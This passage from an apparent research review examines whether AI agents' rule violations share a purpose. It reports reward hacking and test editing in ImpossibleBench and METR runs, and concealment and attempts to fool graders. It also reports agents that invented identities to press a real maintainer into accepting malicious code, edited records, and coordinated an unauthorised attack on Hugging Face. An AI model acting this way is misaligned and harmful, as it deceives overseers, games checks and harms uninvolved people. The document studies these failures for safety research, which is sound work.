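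How often a model violates its instructions can vary widely even when the violations all serve the same purpose. Purpose is harder to measure than frequency. Ten violations may use ten techniques for one purpose, so whether they appear to follow a pattern depends on how finely researchers describe them. It also depends on how researchers collect them, because counting only the violations that raise a score guarantees that pattern in the results.

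### Asking the model afterwards

METR's June 2025 report on reward hacking gives the clearest evidence that a model can recognise its own violation. When METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no all ten times (section 1). METR asked after o3 had made the plan, so the answers don't show that o3 had considered the mismatch while planning.

Other records come closer to showing knowing violations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites cases where models mentioned an instruction against cheating in their reasoning and then ignored it. It also quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models produced during training. In one excerpt, the model planned to have a program report success without doing the work, and finished with "Let's hack". Programmers use "hack" for any quick fix, so the word alone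 doesn't show that the model knew it was cheating, but the plan is hard to mistake for a solution. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, however, models gave explicit reasons for the exploit in 72% of reward hacking episodes, and often presented it as legitimate problem-solving.

METR also tried five wordings of the instructions, with these results, which Rogero reproduces:

| Wording | Reward hacking |
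|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| A request to stick to methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A ban on cheating | 80% |
| A ban on reward hacking | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts because the work would support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per wording. With so few runs, the differences between wordings could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the high rates under an explicit ban. Those rates show a strong propensity to reward hack, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of the violations, because reward hacking raises the score by definition.

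### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created coding tasks in which any pass is a violation. They took problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 when the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that the original correct fix or an unchanged program could pass.

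The strictest prompt told the model not to change the tests or tailor its code to pass a flawed one, and to stop and explain the flaw if it found one. Under a version of this prompt, GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained problems rather than repairs to large programs.

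Zhong and colleagues counted only passes, so the shared purpose is partly a matter of definition. But a model that made mistakes at random would almost never write a program that passes. If the tests require both 2 and 3 for the same input, for example, an ordinary function fails whatever it returns.

The models reached this same result in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of theirs. If each cheat used only one method, two randomly chosen GPT-5 cheats would share a method at most about 40% of the time, compared with at least 62% for two cheats by the same Claude model. GPT-5's violations would therefore look varied if classified by method, though they all had the same result.

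It is less certain that each violation was a knowing one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had found the flaw in a test when it broke the explicit ban by reversing a condition, since it left a comment explaining why the original condition could not hold. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the task by citing compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

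A further experiment, which let the models hand a task to a person if they found an error in it, gives better evidence of what they could recognise. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models did only slightly worse on the original tasks, so they were not giving up at every difficulty. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of the contradictions it had previously worked around. Without the option to hand over a task, the software had reported each failed submission to the model and let it try again, which worked against the instruction to stop.

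GPT-5's overall cheating rate of 54% could mean that it always cheats on the same 54% of tasks or that it cheats on each task in 54% of runs. If we count cheating as the failure, error-incoherence would be 0 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, even though the purpose of the cheating would be the same in both.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one example, the model extracted hidden material that described the expected answer.

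METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates shows that the cheating worked on tasks that strongly affect the result. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. Every recorded attempt at those tasks therefore involved cheating, though the rate on other tasks may be different.

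The definition covers exploits that no instruction forbids, so not every case is a knowing violation. But METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment suggests that a model has recognised how others would judge the act. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

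### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a piece of protected data. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

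Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a public software project, so they are not independent observations. The agent invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The runs were not fully separate either, because later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

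These actions are still better evidence about direction than the coding results. AISI listed them because they went beyond the scope of the test, whatever their purpose, so an erratic system could also have had actions unrelated to the task on such a list. AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as attempts to find a path into the simulated network and retrieve the data.

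They are weaker evidence that the agents knew they were breaking a rule. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Nor did it specifically forbid them to manipulate people. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Editing the record suggests that the agent expected the maintainer to object, but an agent playing a part in an imagined exercise might do the same.

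### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The instructions here were much clearer. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and was told that any other route would count as a failure. The creators of the test estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents were accidentally given an impossible task.

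Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent of them took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The participation rate therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes all the runs or only agents that had found the board.

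According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents' other projects are also evidence that they knew when they were acting improperly. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. They then spent days looking for ways to make such answers appear legitimate, which required knowing what a legitimate answer would look like.

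The agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to fool the nonexistent check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

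Several agents near the end of their budgets risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would give the other agents information. The agent that had proposed one type of these experiments dropped its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the benefit.

The 700 participants read one another's messages and handed out assignments, so they do not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence for a tendency. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

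Separate runs prevent agents from influencing one another. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In 18 independent runs, the model tried to recover the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. Because the count includes failed attempts, it shows the same aim recurring even when the model gained nothing from it.

### Newer and more capable models

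How often a model breaks the rules depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in browsing and workplace settings. In another OpenAI comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, contrasts this result with outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on software projects and created fake identities. A perfect record in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

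Findings about capability in general are also mixed. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same overall, but Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking. Difficulty doesn't have a consistent effect either. Models cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy, whereas Thaman found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating on harder variants.

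### Rewards, unclear instructions and awareness of tests

Training that rewards passing is the simplest explanation for violations sharing a direction (section 2). Rogero describes a directly relevant experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers trained o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program preferred, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed.

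But an objective of passing by any means doesn't fit all the evidence. GPT-5 usually handed over its task when Zhong and colleagues gave it that option, even though doing so could not earn a pass. The agents that put their own tasks at risk don't fit it either, unless training had also taught them to help other agents, which a researcher told Wijk and colleagues it had done in certain cases. The agents also tried to satisfy a grader that did not exist, when the real one would already have passed them. A learned habit of satisfying whatever they believe is judging them fits their behaviour better than an accurate pursuit of reward does.

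Unclear instructions partly explain how often violations occur. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told the model to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible. A model that tailored its code to the tests could reasonably claim to be following instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of tasks when the prompt no longer mentioned passing. The strictest prompt reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3. In AISI's test, errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Yet agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had the necessary instructions.

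An agent that misreads the rules will still pursue its goal, so violations caused by misunderstanding can also consistently serve that goal. Misunderstanding mainly reduces the number of violations that we can call knowing. An agent that sincerely thinks a shortcut is allowed has little reason to hide it, so the attempts at disguise are better evidence of knowing violations than the violation count.

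A model that believes it is being tested may treat the rules as part of a game, or it may behave better than usual because it expects scrutiny. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation, and warns that if later models show less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. Similar conduct also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. Both behaviours make work look more finished or reliable than it is, which resembles the pattern seen in the tests.

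### Occasional in timing, uniform in direction

The timing of these violations gives some support to the view that models fail inconsistently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in only about a fifth of its runs. Small changes in the prompt had large effects on GPT-5's behavior. The Hugging Face attack began somewhat like an industrial accident, with unsolvable tasks and a shared system that let supposedly isolated agents communicate.

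Most of these violations served the same goal, which was to complete the task or have it marked as complete. This is evidence against Hägele and colleagues' view that failures on complex tasks won't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. The agent that invented identities to get its code approved, for example, was still pursuing its task, through steps that would make little sense as random errors.

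This evidence favours the second version of the case for systematic failure, in which a model learns what training rewarded and the reward was flawed. Hägele and colleagues can largely accept that version (section 3). The evidence gives less support to the first version, in which a model has a lasting goal of its own that conflicts with its developers' goals. A narrow habit of seeking passing results could explain most of what these agents did, though it might not stay narrow. Rogero reports that Anthropic found learning to reward hack made models much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research.

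The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to whether copies of a model would work together towards an unintended goal (sections 2 and 5). Hundreds of copies spent days on one unauthorised project and divided the work among themselves. However, they sometimes undid each other's work, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

Communication spread the project but can't explain how it began. Agents with impossible tasks were already looking for ways to cheat before they had any contact, and many of them discovered one another by searching the same shared system.

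## How researchers test and train for consistency

Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of AISI's 43 runs (section 8). If the runs were independent, a test of only five would have had about a 31% chance of finding no unsanctioned action. To study a system that usually behaves well, researchers need either many more runs or a way to learn more from each one.

### How much a clean record proves

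If an agent breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%, and it takes about 3,000 such runs to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. But according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often report an agent's success rate from a single run.

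Researchers summarise repeated benchmark runs in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs has a pass@8 of almost 100% but a pass^8 of only 43% (0.9⁸). Pass@8 suits a programmer who can check eight attempts and keep one that works, while pass^8 suits a company whose agent has to serve eight customers in a row correctly.

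*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas for estimating both from *n* runs with *c* successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. An agent with a 90% success rate has a true pass^8 of 0.43, but the estimate from ten runs is 9/45, or 0.20, if nine succeed and 1 if all ten do. Ten runs are therefore far too few to estimate it reliably. The formulas also assume that earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones, which was not true in AISI's test (section 8).

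Raising the single-run rate to the power *k* works only if nothing ties the runs together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if runs share some hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high as this calculation suggests, and usually higher. The difficulty of a task is such a condition. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its average pass^8 is 90%. It follows from the formula in section 5 that, when each task is a single pass-or-fail test,

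error-incoherence = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

Anyone who publishes both success rates has therefore also published the share of error that comes from variance.

Recent benchmarks show models failing some tasks intermittently and others every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs rather than at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 54% of one group of tasks, but in all three on only 31%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so it succeeded on each task either in all three attempts or in none. Three attempts are weak evidence that this pattern would hold over more.

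### Estimating rare failures

Researchers can forecast some failures before seeing one, because a model's chance of misbehaving on a given query is usually small but not zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each query in a small test set and tracked how the highest value grew as they added queries.

They found that if *p* is the highest probability of the behaviour among *n* queries, −ln *p* shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its earlier value. The same factor gives about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

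Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or keep it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

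These were 2024 models. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. It also relies on only the ten riskiest queries in the test set, so an unlucky sample can make a forecast inaccurate.

A different approach makes the failure common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version of it. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and gave each bad one a weight:

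weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples estimates how often the original model would give a bad answer. If half of the unsafe version's answers are bad, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. On small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

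However, the rate of rare failures does not show what they have in common. To find out whether they serve one purpose, researchers need a representative sample of them, which is harder to get than a rate. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion responses from a very small model to establish what its rare behaviours looked like. They then tested methods for producing such examples with less computation. The behaviours were simple, such as using a profane word, and as rare as one response in 100,000.

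No method produced realistic examples of the behaviour with little effort. Instructing the model to show the behaviour was easy but produced examples unlike those that arise on their own. Training the model on real examples eventually produced closer matches, but finding enough real examples required sampling the model about a million times. A tester who provokes a model into cheating may therefore get a misleading picture of how, and perhaps why, it cheats unprovoked.

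### Replaying real conversations

Another way to make tests representative is to take them from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with one OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had the next model write a new one. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

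The replays correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release in 84% of the cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had committed in advance to comparing their forecasts with the assumption that no rate would change. The forecasts were no more accurate overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from technical differences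 between the replays and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

Replays have the same sampling limit as any other test, so a million of them would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### Automated audits

Researchers also have language models invent scenarios, because the situations that worry researchers most rarely occur in real conversations. In Petri, an audit tool released in 2025, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the result. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a companion tool, Bloom, as a way to examine a single behaviour in more depth.

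AISI used Petri to find out whether Mythos 5's conduct in July was a one-off. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises. Each came with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model attacked someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did:

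| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
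| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last column affects how to interpret the middle one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail. A more skilled model with the same tendency might have gone ahead.

An audit's results also depend on whether the target believes the scenario. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% may be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. Conversely, a model may behave well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models, which hardly ever attacked, did so much more often. The auditor's instructions matter too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the behavior an auditor brings out in a target can depend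 on the context the auditor receives.

### Restoring what the agent may have lost

Once researchers have found a failure, they can change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. In 2026, a reader of Hägele and colleagues' paper proposed sorting failures this way. Researchers would first restate the goal or rule just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of something it once knew. If it still fails, they would give it a way to ask for more information before it acts. If that works, the agent could have recognised the danger but had not looked for it. A failure that persists after both changes may come from a wrong objective. The reader predicted that the first two kinds would account for most failures, especially in long tasks, but reported no experiment.

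Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure since, though several studies bear on parts of it. *Governance Decay* (2026) examines what happens when software condenses an agent's history to save space. Agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in their context took that action once a summary had left the rule out. The study covers seven model families and four condensing methods. The same thing seems to have happened with Summer Yue's inbox, and restating the rule should fix this kind of failure.

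A rule can also lose force while it is still in the model's context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions in long conversations but keep obeying instructions to include something. One explanation is that every reply containing the required element serves as a reminder to include it again, while leaving something out provides no reminder. The paper favours another explanation, that the rule receives less of the model's attention as more text follows it, but its experiment could not fully separate the two.

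The second step resembles the experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand a flawed task to a person (section 8). That option also gave the model an acceptable way to stop, so the drop in cheating doesn't show that the model had lacked information.

In a harder case from AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues took the July run in which Mythos 5 had pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and cut it off just before the model submitted the code. They condensed the history into a summary, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly, outside the task, whether continuing would harm anyone.

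With about four added facts, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 added facts, it still continued in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

The researchers were not testing the 2026 proposal, but their results are evidence against explaining this failure as forgetfulness, since the model had the facts available when it acted. An explicit ban prevented the attack in most runs, so what the model was told did affect whether it attacked. It seems to have responded to a rule but not to the reasons for it. The ban was an imperfect test, because it appeared in a summary that also contained contradictory statements, and developers would normally put such a rule in the main instructions.

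When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave arguments that proved nothing, such as that the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. The count may overstate this bias, because the maintainer was real and the researchers could more easily have overlooked bad arguments for the true conclusion.

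Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued in cases where, if asked, they would have said that continuing would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Combining runs and thinking longer

If the errors differ from run to run, the obvious remedy is to combine several runs. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each question in GPQA, divided them into groups of up to 32, and averaged the probabilities within each group. They then compared ten such groups with one another, as they had earlier compared single answers. With *E* answers in a group,

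variance of the group's answer = variance of a single answer / *E*

and the bias stays the same. A model whose error is half variance would, in groups of 32, have about half the error, and only 3% of what remained would come from variance. Combining runs thus leaves the systematic errors and removes nearly everything else.

Averaging differs from taking a vote, which can make a model more consistent but also wrong more often. If a model picks one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote among 31 runs is wrong about 87% of the time.

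Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think longer before it answers, helped less. They improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the natural difference between a model's shorter and longer runs (section 7). Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives the model more chances to notice a mistake and go back, but companies don't publish how their budgets work.

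Neither averaging nor longer reasoning suits actions that can't be undone. Averaging is no longer possible once an agent has acted (section 3). Longer reasoning can catch a bad plan beforehand, but not a mistake that only shows up in its consequences.

An agent could instead draft its next step several times and take only the step that most drafts agree on. This should prevent a violation that appears in one draft out of ten. It would not have helped with Mythos 5 in AISI's simulation, where every observed run continued under the 16 added facts. More thinking might not have helped either, because as the task went on, the model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated.

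### Whether training removes a failure or makes it rarer

Developers would rather train a failure away than use a majority vote to remove it each time, but it is hard to tell whether the training has worked. If training cuts a model's rate of violations from 10% to 0.1%, there is a 97% chance that thirty test runs afterwards will show no violations. Error-incoherence doesn't help them check, because on a single test it rises as failures become rarer (section 5).

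Angell and colleagues looked for such remnants in five small open models with safety training. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, first taking only its most probable answer and then sampling 10,000 answers at random. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74% in the second. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

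Errors by the automatic judge may explain some of this. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Safety training had therefore probably made harmful answers to many requests rare without eliminating them. Likewise, after the training by Ahn and colleagues described in section 4, their model still missed about a third of the flawed questions.

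Researchers also look for the effects of training by comparing successive models. In AISI's audit, the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The drop could be a real improvement, but the newer model was also better at recognising when its conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

The same doubt applies to tests of how well training reduces scheming. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on a set of these from *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, and on several tests of reward hacking. In both groups, the model reasoned about its oversight in more than 60% of runs, compared with 0.12% in ordinary use. If misconduct on such tests falls after training, the model may be behaving better in general or only when it suspects a test.

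Training may also work in one setting and not another. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to direct questions about harm but less well to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to details of that training. Developers could check for this by measuring a model's answers and actions before and after training. If only the answers improved, the gap between understanding and behaviour would have grown.

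Replayed conversations are promising for that comparison because GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in them as in real use. Long tasks are harder to replay because the tools must respond to whatever the agent does. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to imitate the tools. In one setup, the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, and could read from network services. With these resources, its imitations were hard to tell from real sessions: another model asked to pick out the real one chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.
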